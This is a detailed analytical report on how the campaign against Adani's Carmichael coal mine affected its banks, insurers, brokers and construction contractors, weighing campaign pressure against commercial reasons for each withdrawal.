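Westpac (2017) set two conditions for lending to any new thermal coal project, and Carmichael failed both. The first limited lending to "existing coal producing basins", which excluded the Galilee Basin. The second required coal with an energy content of at least 6,300 kilocalories per kilogram as delivered, including moisture, which the bank said corresponded to the best 15% of mines worldwide. Carmichael's coal is well below this minimum. Eco-Business gives a figure of 4,950 kilocalories, while Market Forces cites 5,200 from Adani's evidence to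 the Land Court.

North Coast Voices' *Westpac Bank pledges not to finance new thermal coal mines or projects* (2017) reproduces the full policy text, which applied the conditions to new mines "including those of existing customers". This mattered because Adani was an existing customer through the port loan.

Westpac's policy allowed it to reject the mine that the protesters cared about most and keep most of its coal business. Market Forces pointed out that most mines in the Hunter Valley, a long-established coal region in New South Wales, would pass both tests if they were new. The policy also did not cover extensions to existing mines. The energy threshold made commercial sense too, since power stations pay less for coal that gives off less heat.

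Hartzer defended the decision by saying that the economy did not need the mine and that the bank accepted the 2°C limit (Karp, 2017, *Australia doesn't need Adani's Carmichael coalmine, Westpac chief says*). Adani complained that Westpac had bowed to environmental activists. Matthew Canavan, the federal resources minister, called the bank "wimps" and invited Queenslanders to take their home loans and deposits elsewhere (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Big four banks distance themselves from Adani coalmine*). So conceding to the campaign also risked losing customers of a different political persuasion.

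### Chinese banks, Korean lenders and a trustee

With no Australian bank available, Adani looked to China. It had been discussing a partnership with China Machinery Engineering Corporation (CMEC), a state-owned engineering company, since at least January 2017, and campaigners expected Chinese loans to follow if CMEC joined. Bank of China had lent A$3 billion to Australian coal mining in four deals between 2008 and 2014, an average of about A$756 million per deal, or more than ten times what the big Australian banks typically put in. A few lenders of that size might have replaced a syndicate of dozens, which would have made the many Western refusals much less important.

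Four Chinese banks refused to finance the mine within two weeks in December 2017. China Construction Bank told Market Forces (2017) on 1 December that it was not considering involvement and would not do so in future. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) followed on 3 December, Bank of China (2017) on 5 December and China Merchants Bank by 13 December. Campaigners then counted 28 banks whose statements or policies ruled out financing the mine, up from 11 in April 2015.

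None of these statements criticised the project. Bank of China said in a single sentence that it "has not, and does not intend to," fund the mine. ICBC's *Carmichael Mine Project* (2017) responded to press reports and social media posts that had named the bank as a possible lender, and the bank stressed that it was speaking "without any view on or prejudice towards" the mine. The publicity evidently prompted ICBC to speak, but it is less clear that the publicity determined whether the bank would lend.

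The Chinese embassy told Geoff Cousins, the outgoing president of the Australian Conservation Foundation (ACF), that the CMEC talks had failed through "absence of commercial feasibility", according to the ACF's *No Chinese banking institution has made funding commitments to Adani*. Bob Carr, a former Australian foreign minister, had told Chinese institutions that Australians disliked the project. Two serving ministers, Barnaby Joyce and Steve Ciobo, had lobbied the Chinese government on Adani's behalf, according to Market Forces' *Embassy confirms* (2017). The embassy may have given a commercial reason to avoid taking sides in an Australian dispute, so its explanation is evidence, but not proof, that the project was financially weak.

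In Korea the traditional owners' objections had more effect. The Wangan and Jagalingou council wrote to Korean lenders and fund managers saying that its people had never given free, prior and informed consent, and by early November 2018 three had refused, according to Market Forces (2018). One of them, KDB Infrastructure Investment Asset Management, referred directly to concerns about the mine's development on the council's "ancestral lands", The Wire reported. Later that month Adani announced that it would fund the mine itself, so lenders' refusals could no longer delay construction in the same way.

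Campaigners then pursued the companies behind the port's debt. By August 2020 all five of the port's existing Korean creditors had ruled out lending it more, according to Market Forces' *Five Korean creditors dump Adani's Abbot Point* (2020). In November 2021, five months after miners reached the first coal, the Bank of New York Mellon (BNY Mellon) cut its ties following what Market Forces called a "short and sharp public backlash". BNY Mellon had been the security trustee, which holds a loan's collateral for the lenders but doesn't lend the money itself. The campaign next targeted GLAS, another trustee services firm.

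### The federal loan and Queensland's veto

Public lenders were a possible alternative to the commercial banks. In late August 2015 the federal treasurer, Joe Hockey, hinted that the government was considering a taxpayer-funded loan, according to RenewEconomy's *Carmichael coal mine deeper in doubt as NAB, LG walk away*. By 2017 the Northern Australia Infrastructure Facility (NAIF), a federal lender for projects in the country's north, was considering about A$1 billion for the railway. Nicholas (2017), in *Adani's Bad Month*, wrote that Adani needed the loan to underpin the rest of its fundraising. Private banks would have faced less risk if the government had already paid for much of the line on which the mine depended.

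NAIF had no branches to picket or depositors to lose. It also refused freedom-of-information requests about matters such as conflicts of interest and the dates of its board meetings, Eco-Business reported. Opponents therefore had to use political pressure, and the loan was an easier political target than the mine. Even Alan Jones, a conservative Sydney radio host, denounced the loan as public money for a private venture, according to a commentary in The Conversation.

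Queensland's government could block the loan because NAIF may not lend to a project if the state concerned objects in writing. During the state election campaign of late 2017, the governing Labor Party promised to veto the loan if it won, and it did so that December after winning. The government did not oppose the mine itself, and in April 2017 it had granted Adani a licence to take groundwater until 2077.

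This was a more complete success for campaigners than any single bank's refusal, because Adani could ask another bank but had no other federal infrastructure fund to approach. However, it is harder to credit to pressure on partner companies, because a party seeking votes made the decision.

### The State Bank of India loan

The State Bank of India, which the Indian government controls, was the only large lender that publicly agreed in principle to support the mine. In 2014 it drafted an agreement for a US$1 billion loan, and it later formed a consortium with several other banks. The plan went through several versions over the following years, and ThePrint's *Carmichael project* describes the bank as "dragging its feet" on the money. An agreement in principle normally leaves a bank free to withdraw after examining the project, so the 2014 announcement helped Adani much less than the size of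 the loan suggested.

The State Bank of India also hesitated to lend, which is hard to explain by campaign pressure alone. Most of its customers live far from the reef, and its government owner supported the project, so the methods campaigners had used on Westpac were poorly suited to it. Doubts about whether the mine could repay the loan would explain the hesitation well, although by then a lender also had to consider the attention it would attract.

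### Did protest or the price of coal keep the banks away?

*Divestment, energy incumbency and the global political economy of energy transition*, Giorel Curran's 2020 study of the campaign in *Climate Policy*, supports a moderate version of the campaigners' account. Curran writes that persistent campaigning "helped convince many financiers to decline funding the mine", but that the mine still won approval because fossil fuel finance and the political networks around it were so resilient. This wording allows for other causes, and a study of a single mine cannot show how banks would have treated a similar project that nobody had protested against.

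Lenders had good commercial reasons to refuse. In 2014 an IEEFA analyst called the mine impossible to finance. A year later IEEFA added that the Adani Group was already heavily in debt and that the US$35 billion of new projects it had announced in India in 2015 would compete with Carmichael for money. According to Michael West Media, confidential documents that became public in June 2015 showed that Queensland Treasury officials had serious concerns about Adani's transparency and its ability to finance the project. Lenders to a single mine also care a great deal about who has promised to buy its output, and in July a non-binding letter of intent from the Korean company LG, which had planned to buy four million tonnes of the coal, lapsed.

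If the low coal price had been the only obstacle, banks should have become more willing to lend when it recovered from late 2016. Westpac and the four Chinese banks all refused after that. This is only modest evidence of the campaign's influence, because a project loan can take a decade or more to repay, so a bank cares more about long-term demand than about the current price. India, the intended market, had published an electricity plan in December 2016 with no new coal power stations for the next ten years, as the commentary in The Conversation noted. Lenders therefore risked funding a stranded asset, an investment that loses its value before it has paid for itself. *Stranded Assets in the Coal Export Industry* (Hauenstein, Holz and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a growing risk for thermal coal exporters generally.

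Banks themselves tended to cite their policies. BNP Paribas said its refusal followed responsible financing rules it had adopted several years earlier. ANZ (2021) told a parliamentary committee that its plan to leave thermal coal was part of managing its financial risks, which the banking regulator required it to do. The committee had questioned whether banks were avoiding climate risk by abandoning fossil fuels, so ANZ had good reason to present the decision as ordinary prudence.

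Campaign pressure helped shape some of these policies. Westpac wrote its policy during a long argument with campaigners over what the bank's 2°C commitment meant. People in the industry also saw reputation as a risk in itself. Trade Finance (2017), a magazine for bankers, quoted a source on the "reputational pressure" that many commercial banks felt over coal.

The campaign was probably the main reason banks made their refusals public. Commercial doubts can explain why a bank declined to lend, but not why it said so, since banks seldom discuss loans they have turned down. Even in its August 2017 statement, Commonwealth Bank noted that it generally did not comment on clients. It is much less certain how many banks the campaign persuaded to refuse. Westpac is the most likely to have been persuaded, given its long exchange with campaigners, but no evidence has emerged that it would otherwise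 have lent.

At 2015 coal prices, few banks would have wanted to fund a A$16.5 billion mine and railway in any case. The public refusals may have mattered more in 2018. Lending to Carmichael was more attractive by then because coal prices were much higher and Adani had switched to a shorter, cheaper railway, but most of the obvious lenders would have had to reverse their public refusals to do it.

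## Insurers and insurance brokers

An owner with enough money can do without a bank loan, but it is harder to do without insurance. Contracts between owners and builders usually require both to have it, and one accident can cost more than many years of premiums. The campaign against Carmichael's insurers intensified in 2019, after Adani said it would fund the mine itself.

### What a mine, railway and port need to insure

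During construction, a material damage policy pays to repair unfinished work after a fire or flood. A construction liability policy pays if the work injures outsiders or damages their property. The left-wing newspaper Green Left wrote that a major project also needs insurance for workers' compensation and for damage to plant and equipment. An owner can buy one liability policy for everyone on the site. Main Roads WA's *Construction liability policy wordings*, for example, covers subcontractors "of any tier" if the policyholder has agreed to insure them. Contractors may also need their own policies, such as cover for pollution and for claims against their directors.

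Once the coal is moving, the owner has to insure the finished mine, the trains and the port, along with its liability to others. These operating policies come up for renewal every 12 to 24 months, and each renewal gives campaigners a new chance to press insurers to withdraw.

Construction insurance gives campaigners fewer chances to press insurers to withdraw than policies that come up for renewal. Julian Cusack, who chaired the Lloyd's firm Apollo, explained in an email quoted in Insure Our Future's *Adani insurer Apollo drops Carmichael coal project* that construction policies generally run for a single fixed period and aren't renewed. At Carmichael, the main chances came in late 2019, when policies for early site works ended, and in September 2021, when at least two later policies were due to expire.

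A broker works for the buyer. It describes the project to insurers, negotiates the terms and divides the cover among several companies if it is too large for one. Each insurer is then liable only for its own share, as in NSW Government's *Construction Risks Material Damage* (2022), a policy for a state building programme. If ten insurers each take 10% of a policy and one leaves, the broker has to replace only that 10%, and it can ask the other nine to take a little more.

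Reinsurers insure insurers. They can cover a single named project, known as facultative reinsurance, or agree by treaty to take a share of many policies. According to statements collected by Market Forces, SCOR and AXIS ruled out insurance and facultative reinsurance for new coal mines, but the wording does not mention treaties. A reinsurer with these exclusions could refuse to cover Carmichael directly and still pay part of a claim from it through a treaty.

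Lloyd's of London is a marketplace, not an insurance company. Its syndicates are separate underwriting businesses that often share a policy, and a managing agent runs each syndicate. Lloyd's (2023) counted 52 managing agents, 77 syndicates and 384 brokers. It also counted thousands of offices of coverholders, which are outside firms that can issue policies on a syndicate's behalf. A broker that loses one insurer therefore has many others to try without leaving the market.

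### The Marsh leak

Adani hired the broker Marsh, part of the American company Marsh & McLennan, in 2015 to find cover for the mine. A Marsh employee frustrated by the firm's lack of openness about the project later leaked a set of invoices. The Sydney Morning Herald reported in June 2020 that they showed charges to Adani from Liberty International Underwriters, HDI Global, AXA's subsidiary XL Australia and the reinsurer Aspen Re. According to Gangcuangco's *Marsh employee leaks contentious insurance deal documents*, campaigners had by then listed 16 insurers that refused to cover the mine. The leak was more useful to them than another refusal because it identified companies that had done business with Adani.

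Marsh declined to comment, and Adani said the details were "commercial in confidence". In a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Liberty, HDI and AXA said they had no active policies for Carmichael and would not insure it in future. Liberty and HDI confirmed that they had covered some early site works, going back to 2015. Aspen would not discuss individual policies and said only that it was reviewing its appetite for fossil fuels.

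Liberty's policy had expired in October 2019, but the company still had to deal with defects for another 24 months. An insurer can truthfully say that it has no active policy while it still has obligations to the project. That obligation may also explain why the invoices recorded charges since November 2019, after the policy ended. The press reports do not make clear whether the cover or only the billing began in November.

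AXA told campaigners that it did not insure the mine's assets but insured part of the railway under a multi-year policy that would lapse in 2020. Aspen later promised not to renew any Carmichael policies but refused to say when they would expire.

Only HDI described its exit as a cancellation. It said it had reviewed the project under a coal policy published in April 2019 and "terminated" the cover that October. But Liberty's cover ended in the same month, and Market Forces' *A climate-wrecking partnership* (2021) describes HDI, Liberty and AXA as all refusing to renew. HDI may have ended its cover early, or it may have let it expire and called that a termination.

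### The campaign inside Lloyd's

The invoices were partly out of date when they appeared. According to Market Forces, Marsh had gone to Lloyd's in 2019 as the mainstream insurers withdrew. A leak exposed its talks with Canopius and AXIS, which then collapsed. But by the end of the year, Marsh had found enough cover at Lloyd's for Adani to build the mine and railway.

Campaigners didn't know this at the time. When protesters gathered in the lobby of Marsh's Sydney office on 5 March 2020, Green Left wrote that Adani probably still had no insurer for construction and could not legally build. Marsh kept Adani as a client. It responded to the wider campaign with a 183-word statement of "client engagement principles", as Mining Monthly reported in *Insurance giant refuses to buckle to climate protests*.

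The campaign then moved to Lloyd's itself. Insurance Post's *Lloyd's bosses bombarded with 'calendar jam' as insurers targeted on Twitter* reported that in October 2020 supporters filled the diaries of syndicates' chief executives with calendar invitations and criticised their companies on social media. Supporters also held an online rally. The organisers' attendance figures range from over 500, according to Insure Our Future, to more than 1,700, according to 350.org's release on Apollo.

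Apollo confirmed its exit that month. Cusack wrote that Apollo had a share in one construction liability policy, which would end in September 2021, and would provide no cover after that. Apollo had also recently declined to join another policy for the port and railway, so Adani was evidently still looking for insurers. Adani had about eleven months' notice that it would need to replace Apollo.

Brit followed in February 2021. It said that it had never insured the mine itself and did not plan to renew cover for any other works directly associated with the project. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that campaigners now counted 26 syndicates that would not insure the mine. In June, Ascot said it would not renew its policy when it expired that September. According to Market Forces' *Adani loses 5th current insurer for its Carmichael coal project* (2021), Ascot was the fifth current insurer to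 make such a promise, after Aspen, Apollo, Brit and Tokio Marine Kiln.

Persuading syndicates one at a time was slow, so campaigners also wanted a market-wide rule. Lloyd's had published its first environmental policy in December 2020, asking managing agents to provide no new cover for coal mines from January 2022. According to Insurance Times, Insure Our Future, a coalition that presses insurers to leave fossil fuels, called on Lloyd's chairman, Bruce Carnegie-Brown, to forbid new or renewed insurance for Carmichael. But the environmental policy remained a request, and because it applied to "new" cover, there was room to argue about whether it included a mine that was already insured.

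Global Reinsurance reported that by December 2022, 28 Lloyd's managing agents, including those running nine of the ten largest syndicates, had told campaigners they would not insure the mine. Lloyd's counted 52 managing agents, so about 24 had made no such promise. Many of those probably had no interest in coal mines, but Adani needed only a few that did.

Insiders told Market Forces that Probitas, a Lloyd's syndicate, insured the Carmichael railway, the Bowen Rail haulage company and the port. Market Forces put the claim to Probitas and Lloyd's in late October 2022, and neither replied, according to its *Lloyd's and Probitas1492 named as Adani Carmichael coal insurers* (2022). Protesters rallied at the syndicate's London office in December. Over the following months they delivered giant Valentine's cards, covered the front of the building with black paint and staged a "die-in".

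In July 2023 Probitas's chief executive, Ash Bathia, wrote in a letter that the company had stopped insuring the mine "at the end of last year" and would stop insuring the railway and related activities when those policies expired in the next quarter. Insure Our Future's *Lloyd's of London Insurer Probitas Exits Controversial Adani Coal Mine* quotes the letter, which confirmed that Probitas had also covered the mine, something the original tip-off had not mentioned.

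By Bathia's dates, the mine's cover ended within weeks of the first rally and before the cards, the paint and the die-in. That makes it harder to credit the protests with ending the cover, as the policy may simply have expired. The protests more plausibly led to the promise about the railway, because Probitas was still insuring the railway and had ignored Market Forces for months. Dominic Hoare, chief underwriting officer of Munich Re's syndicate at Lloyd's, thought such pressure "very effective", since reputation affects an insurer's share price.

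Most of the known insurers left by letting their cover run out, as their own statements and Market Forces' records show.

| Insurer | What it covered | How the cover ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | Preliminary site works | Due to expire on 30 September 2019 |
| HDI | Early site works | "Terminated" in October 2019 |
| Liberty | Early site works | Expired in October 2019, with 24 months of obligations for defects |
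| AXA | Part of the railway | Due to lapse in 2020 |
| Aspen | Not disclosed | Promised not to renew; gave no expiry date |
| Tokio Marine Kiln | Not disclosed | Ruled out future policies |
| Brit | Works associated with the project, not the mine itself | No plan to renew |
| Apollo | Construction liability | Due to end in September 2021 |
| Ascot | The project, in unspecified part | Due to expire in September 2021 |
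| Probitas | The mine and railway, and reportedly haulage and the port | Mine cover ceased at the end of 2022; the rest was due to expire the next year |

An insurer that waits for its policy to expire keeps the premium it has already earned and breaks no contract. The owner stays covered while its broker looks for a replacement. The campaign could therefore persuade all of these companies to stop insuring the mine without causing a gap in its cover.

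### Smaller brokers and underwriting agencies

Campaigners had also begun to target brokers, since each could reach hundreds of insurers. Aon told a customer in September 2020 that it was not involved with Carmichael, and Gallagher ruled the project out in April 2021. Marsh confirmed in June 2022 that it had ended its relationship with Adani, according to Market Forces' *World's largest insurance broker cuts ties with Adani Carmichael coal mine* (2022). Campaigners credited their pressure for Marsh's departure. But according to the tip-off about Lockton, Adani appointed Lockton on 29 May, before Marsh's departure became public, so it is unclear whether Marsh resigned or Adani replaced it.

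Lockton's refusal to work for Adani was less complete than it first appeared. It told its staff and clients in writing that it was not working for Adani Australia. It also told Market Forces that it never would, but refused to put that promise in writing, according to Market Forces' *Lockton rejects Adani's Carmichael coal mine* (2022).

With the largest brokers gone or unwilling to comment, campaigners now name less well-known firms. Market Forces says Austbrokers, part of the Australian company AUB Group, is helping Adani obtain insurance for the mine and port. It believes another broker, Oneglobal, and two underwriting agencies, Epsilon and Criterion, have also been involved. The group doesn't publish its evidence for these claims.

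If the entries are right, the insurance has become harder to trace as well as to arrange. An underwriting agency issues policies on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk, so a campaigner who identifies the agency may still not learn which insurers would pay a claim. Small brokers and agencies also have fewer household customers to lose than a company like AXA.

### A contractor that could not buy cover

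The best evidence that anyone lost insurance comes from one of Adani's contractors. BMD Constructions, which was building part of the railway, told a federal parliamentary inquiry in 2021 that it had asked 33 underwriters in Australia, Europe, the United States and Asia for public liability cover. All of them refused because the client was Adani's mining company or an affiliate, according to BMD's submission, quoted in Market Forces' *Adani contractor unable to find insurance for Carmichael coal work* (2021). About ten others declined to cover environmental damage. BMD's existing insurer cut cover for BMD's directors by almost half and excluded claims connected with the projects.

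BMD was a diversified builder and could still insure its other work. It attached one insurer's terms to the submission, and these excluded any claim from work for any Adani company. HDI told campaigners that, as far as it knew, it had excluded Carmichael even from its cover for significant suppliers. An insurer's refusal to cover the mine could therefore affect companies that had never bought a policy for it.

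The gap put BMD in breach of its contracts. Slezak (2021), in *Adani mine contractor left asking government for finance after insurers flee*, reported that Adani would no longer have been legally required to make progress payments of A$20 million a month and that 600 jobs were at risk. BMD had reason to stress the danger because it wanted the government to insure the industry, but it is unlikely to have exaggerated its own breach of contract in public without good cause.

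Work on the railway continued despite the refusals. Market Forces later said that Adani had to take on BMD's risk. If so, the refusals moved the cost of a serious accident from insurers to Adani.

### Coal companies' plans to insure themselves

The inquiry also heard from Paul Flynn, the chief executive of Whitehaven Coal, according to *Insurers acting unfairly on coal, inquiry hears* in the trade publication Insurance News. He said the coal industry was exploring self-insurance and that its claims were very low compared with the premiums it paid. If Flynn was right about the claims, insurers were turning away profitable business.

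A company can insure itself through a captive, an insurer it owns and pays premiums to. In an IEEFA commentary, *Captive insurers threaten an orderly coal exit*, Holmes (2021) called captives a normal arrangement that can suit large companies with strong finances and varied risks. Coal companies were reportedly discussing one with a provider called Picnic Labs. Holmes objected that without commercial insurers in the market, nobody could check whether the premiums were adequate, and that taxpayers might have to pay to clean up a mine if its owner collapsed.

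Companies can also pool their risks in a mutual fund. In August 2021 miners were trying to set one up for Australian coal, and campaigners immediately asked reinsurers and brokers to boycott it, according to Market Forces' *Coal miner insurance mutual a desperate and dangerous attempt to prolong coal* (2021). Putting pressure on reinsurers was sensible because a fund with only a few large mines as members could struggle to pay for one disaster and would probably need reinsurance.

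In *The Prudential Regulation of Investment in Australia's Export Industries* (2021), the majority of an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government help the resources sector create a "self-funding insurance model". It also wanted the competition regulator to investigate whether insurers and banks had broken the law by denying cover or finance to lawful industries. According to *Report proposes 'self-funding' insurance model for export industries*, the Greens senator Dorinda Cox replied that the point of insurance is to pool risk, and that the plan could end with the state underwriting coal.

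Adani also wanted the fund. In Bravus' *Call for political parties to back Australia's coal mining communities* (2022), Adani's Australian chief executive, Lucas Dow, called on all parties to ensure that coal communities could get affordable insurance. Market Forces reported that Dow was seeking public support for a miners' self-insurance scheme. The Australian Government (2024) said of all 13 recommendations that too much time had passed for a substantive response. Adani has not disclosed whether Carmichael uses a captive or a mutual.

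### Did Adani ever lose its cover?

There is no public evidence that Adani itself was ever uninsured. It said much the same about its insurance in June 2020, in May 2021 and shortly before the first exports, when a spokesperson told Wood, in *Adani insists insurance is in place and coal weeks away from exporting*, that the company had the "requisite insurance" for the mine and railway. The mine began exporting coal around the end of 2021, although Market Forces had thought in May that Adani might be unable to find insurance from the last quarter of that year.

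Neither side's account shows how well insured the mine was. Adani keeps its insurers, premiums and policy limits confidential. "Requisite insurance" could mean generous cover or a small policy with a very large excess (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays), and a mine can operate with either.

Insurance almost certainly became more expensive, but the available figures are for the industry, not Carmichael itself. Insurance News's *Coal war* reported that companies told the inquiry of premium increases as high as 600%, or seven times the previous price. InDaily Queensland's *Adani accuses banks of acting against national interest* (2021) reported that David Hartigan of Field Engineers, a firm in the coal-services town of Mackay, said its insurance cost 18 times as much as six years earlier and that it had borrowed to pay for it. These are likely to be among the worst cases, since the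 witnesses were asking for help. Insurance prices were also rising generally, which Holmes attributed to natural catastrophes and low interest rates.

The upward pressure on premiums continued after the mine opened. Adam Battista, a broker with coal clients, said in 2024 that cover was still available from insurers in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, but with a "moral loading" on the premium that was unrelated to the risk. Clients also had to bear more of any loss themselves, Battista told Insurance News in *'Moral challenge' jacks up rates for coal mining sector*. Large coal companies could absorb these costs, but the smaller businesses that worked for them were in trouble because they needed insurance to get contracts and didn't have the money to go without it.

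## Engineering and construction contractors

A bank that refuses a mine in Queensland can lend the money elsewhere, but a local construction firm that turns down a big job may have to lay people off, because its crews and machinery need work nearby. Few contractors sell anything to the public, so campaigners could not threaten to close accounts or cancel car insurance, as they could with banks and insurers. A contractor that left halfway through a job also risked a claim for damages, whereas an insurer could wait for its policy to expire.

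Campaigners therefore concentrated on contractors' staff and other clients, and some tried to raise the cost of the work. Adani later alleged that Galilee Blockade had threatened to occupy contractors' offices and worksites unless they dropped the project (*Adani Mining Pty Ltd v Pennings*, Supreme Court of Queensland, 2021). Ben Pennings, the group's spokesman, admitted some of the allegations about protests at worksites between 2017 and 2020. The companies affected included Downer, AECOM and Wagners.

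Other clients could also press contractors to work on the mine. In 2019 Ian Macfarlane of the Queensland Resources Council warned that mining companies would see engineering firms that gave in to activists as "less reliable", The Fifth Estate reported. So a contractor that worked mainly for miners could lose more by refusing work on Carmichael than by accepting it.

### Downer and the mining contract

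Adani had chosen Downer, a large Australian services company, to build and run the mine. From 2014 it gave Downer letters of award, which name the winner of a contract, usually before the final terms are settled. An early Galilee Blockade post, quoted in an appeal ruling on Queensland Judgments, valued the work at $2 billion, while Crikey (2021) puts the conditional contract at $2.6 billion. Later letters may account for the difference. Downer would have earned either sum only if Adani went ahead with the mine.

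On 18 December 2017 Downer and Adani cancelled all the letters by mutual agreement. Downer's *Carmichael Coal Mine Update* (2017) explained only that Adani had decided to operate the mine itself, and promised help with the transition until the end of March. Adani linked its decision to Queensland's veto of the railway loan the week before. It also said it wanted production costs in the industry's lowest quarter, according to International Mining's *Adani opts to go owner operator with Carmichael and cancels intended Downer* (2017). An owner that runs its own mine saves the contractor's profit margin but has to find the equipment and expertise itself.

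Both sides later gave the protesters more credit. Pennings told The Fifth Estate in 2019 that Galilee Blockade had "used direct action to kill off" the contract. When Adani sued him the following year, it also argued that the campaign had driven Downer away, forcing it to run the mine itself and cut the planned output from 30 Mtpa to 10 Mtpa. In 2017, Adani was still looking for lenders and had good reason to present the split as its own choice, but by 2020 it was seeking damages and needed to show that the campaign had hurt it.

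The timing suggests that money was the main cause. Galilee Blockade had been campaigning since January 2015, but Downer kept its letters of award for almost three years and gave them up within days of the loan veto, when Adani had no outside finance for the mine. Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard, tied the cancellation to the failed loan. The protests may have made Downer less willing to wait for Adani to find other money, but Downer never said so or promised to stay away from Carmichael.

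Downer would have been hard to replace at the mine's original size. Only two contractors, Downer and Thiess, were considered capable of running a 60 Mtpa operation, according to an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report cited by Rediff (2017). A mine one-sixth as large could use smaller firms.

### AECOM, Aurecon, Cardno and Greyhound

AECOM, the American engineering firm that designed the railway, left mainly for commercial reasons. In May 2018 it said it had finished the current phase of design and withdrawn all its staff, but that "a commercial agreement remains in place", according to DNA's *US firm AECOM moves out Adani's Oz rail link project* (2018). That September the Australian Financial Review reported that AECOM was trying to recover A$16.9 million in unpaid fees, the disputed part of its bill, through Queensland's building regulator.

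AECOM's client was Carmichael Rail Network, an Adani subsidiary that had reported no employees and only $1,000 in assets for the year to March 2017. Market Forces used the dispute to warn other contractors that Adani might not pay them. Galilee Blockade had also targeted AECOM, and Adani later blamed Pennings for AECOM's departure. But AECOM had completed a phase of work and was owed millions, which was reason enough to stop without the protests. Adani replaced the long railway with a shorter one in the same month the claim became public.

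Pressure mattered more at Aurecon, an engineering consultancy that had worked at the Abbot Point terminal since 2005, six years before Adani took over the port. Campaigners sought out its employees and the students it hoped to hire. According to Market Forces' *Aurecon attempts to spin its way off the Adani List* (2019), Aurecon's representatives told students at careers fairs that the company was not working on the Carmichael project, which they defined as the mine and railway without the port.

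Aurecon announced in August 2019 that it would stop work after its current phase and move its staff to other clients over six to nine months. It also ruled out all other projects for the Adani group. Adani told The Quint that it was surprised and knew of no commercial dispute with Aurecon. It blamed "extremists" but insisted that their campaign had failed. An owner would normally prefer to blame a contractor's departure on commercial reasons, so Adani's reaction is fairly strong evidence that the campaign succeeded with Aurecon. The practical effect was limited, because Adani was already talking to other firms about taking over the work, according to Mining Weekly's *Adani loses engineering firm*.

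Cardno, another engineering firm, was unusually open about why it would do no further work for Adani. It said that Adani had been controversial with Cardno's staff and "other customers of the company", and it reported no commercial dispute. A consultancy depends on repeat business and on engineers who can find jobs elsewhere, so an objection from a client or a senior engineer would bother it, perhaps much more than protesters outside its office.

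Like a bank, the bus company Greyhound Australia sold directly to the public. It had agreed to provide transport for the construction of the railway until 31 March 2020, under a preliminary commitment to the builder BMD. In early 2020 it announced that it would not sign a longer contract, citing "the best interests of our staff, customers, and partners". It could finish the work it had promised and leave without breaking an agreement. Greyhound's public explanation fits campaign pressure better than a commercial dispute, although the company did not disclose the longer contract's value.

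Some companies on Market Forces' list did not cite environmental reasons for refusing. NRW Holdings, a mining and civil contractor, mentioned Adani only as an example of the kind of risk it would avoid after a commercial dispute over an earlier project. The rail freight company Genesee & Wyoming Australia said it had been approached and had decided not to take part, but gave no reason in its statement on the list.

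### Siemens and the signalling contract

Siemens, the German engineering group, signed a contract on 10 December 2019 to supply signalling for the railway, and Adani announced it the next day. The order covered signal lights, equipment rooms, level crossings and traffic control systems, according to Stop Adani's *Siemens & Adani's coal expansion in Australia*. DW's *Activists outraged as Siemens backs Australian coal project* put its value at roughly €18 million (US$20 million), which was about A$29 million at the time.

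Siemens at first defended the contract by citing the mine's approvals and support from Australia's major parties. Its chief executive, Joe Kaeser, then said on Twitter that he had not heard of the order and would look into it. Australia was suffering catastrophic bushfires that summer, which made a coal contract especially awkward for a company that had pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030. More than 57,000 Germans signed a petition asking Siemens to cancel, RenewEconomy reported, and campaigners protested outside the company's Munich headquarters.

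Kaeser announced on 12 January 2020 that Siemens would keep the contract. Kaeser (2020) justified the decision in *Joe Kaeser on Adani Carmichael project*, writing that governments, courts and the Wangan and Jagalingou people had approved the mine. He argued that the project would go ahead without Siemens, since competitors had also bid for the signalling. He saw "practically no legally and economically responsible way" to end the contract, and thought that a supplier that broke its promises would lose its customers' trust. He added that Siemens could leave if Adani violated its environmental obligations.

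Some of these reasons are more convincing than others. The Wangan and Jagalingou were in fact divided over the mine. Kaeser also quoted a letter in which Matthew Canavan, the federal resources minister, urged him not to "bow to the pressure of anti-Adani protestors". Canavan wrote it on 18 December, eight days after Siemens signed, so it could only have influenced the decision to keep the contract. The argument about competitors was stronger, because another firm probably could have supplied the signals. But almost any supplier could say the same, and if enough had refused, Adani would have had fewer bids and might have paid more.

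The contract was probably the main obstacle to withdrawing. Before 10 December, Siemens could have turned the project down and lost one order, which Kaeser called "very small" in relative terms. After signing, it faced a possible damages claim and the risk that railways and governments would doubt its word on much larger contracts. Kaeser conceded that Siemens "should have been wiser about this project beforehand" and said he might have acted differently had it been his own company. Withdrawing would have been expensive but possible. The contract's terms are confidential, but Siemens could afford to pay damages on an order of this size.

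At Siemens' annual meeting in February, Vera Diehl, a portfolio manager at the fund company Union, said that Siemens "would never have signed this order" if it had properly examined the environmental and reputational risks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investors criticise Siemens over Adani contract* (2020) reproduces her remarks from a press report. Kaeser had not known about the contract, which suggests that nobody had treated it as a serious risk to the company, though Diehl's criticism is easier to make in hindsight.

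Campaigners had little chance to warn Kaeser. They could have put pressure on all the bidders during the tender period only if they had known who was bidding. As Siemens' main concession, Kaeser promised a sustainability committee to catch such projects earlier. It would have outside members and the power to stop sensitive projects, even those in which Siemens was only indirectly involved. He offered a seat to the leader of the German branch of Fridays for Future, the youth climate movement, but she declined and suggested an environmental expert instead.

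The right to withdraw over environmental violations gave opponents another way to press Siemens. In late January, two public-interest legal practices wrote to Kaeser about the contract and Adani's environmental obligations (Environmental Defenders Office, *Letter to Siemens Re The Adani Group*, 2020). Siemens still supplied the signalling through its subsidiary Siemens Mobility.

### The companies that did the work

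After Downer left, Adani divided the work among many companies. "Adani is now negotiating multiple smaller contracts and we're onto them," Pennings said in 2019. This gave campaigners more companies to approach, but each was less important to the project and easier to replace.

| Company | Work at Carmichael |
|---|---|
| BMD | A section of the railway; the project's biggest contractor |
| Martinus Rail | Part of the railway |
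| Lantrak | Haulage for BMD on the western half of the rail corridor |
| Decmil | Three temporary camps along the railway, for A$40 million |
| DRA Global | The coal handling and preparation plant, for A$140 million |
| Wagners | Materials and services for roads, camps, dams and civil works |
| MacKellar Group | Land clearing, topsoil removal and the first cut of the open pit |

BMD, Martinus and MacKellar were privately owned, so campaigners could not confront their directors at annual shareholders' meetings as they could at ANZ and Siemens. None of the three depended on household customers. A large contract could also provide a bigger share of a regional firm's income than signalling did for Siemens, and many of the firm's employees and neighbours wanted the mine. MacKellar advertised that it had grown to provide "the majority of services at this new mine".

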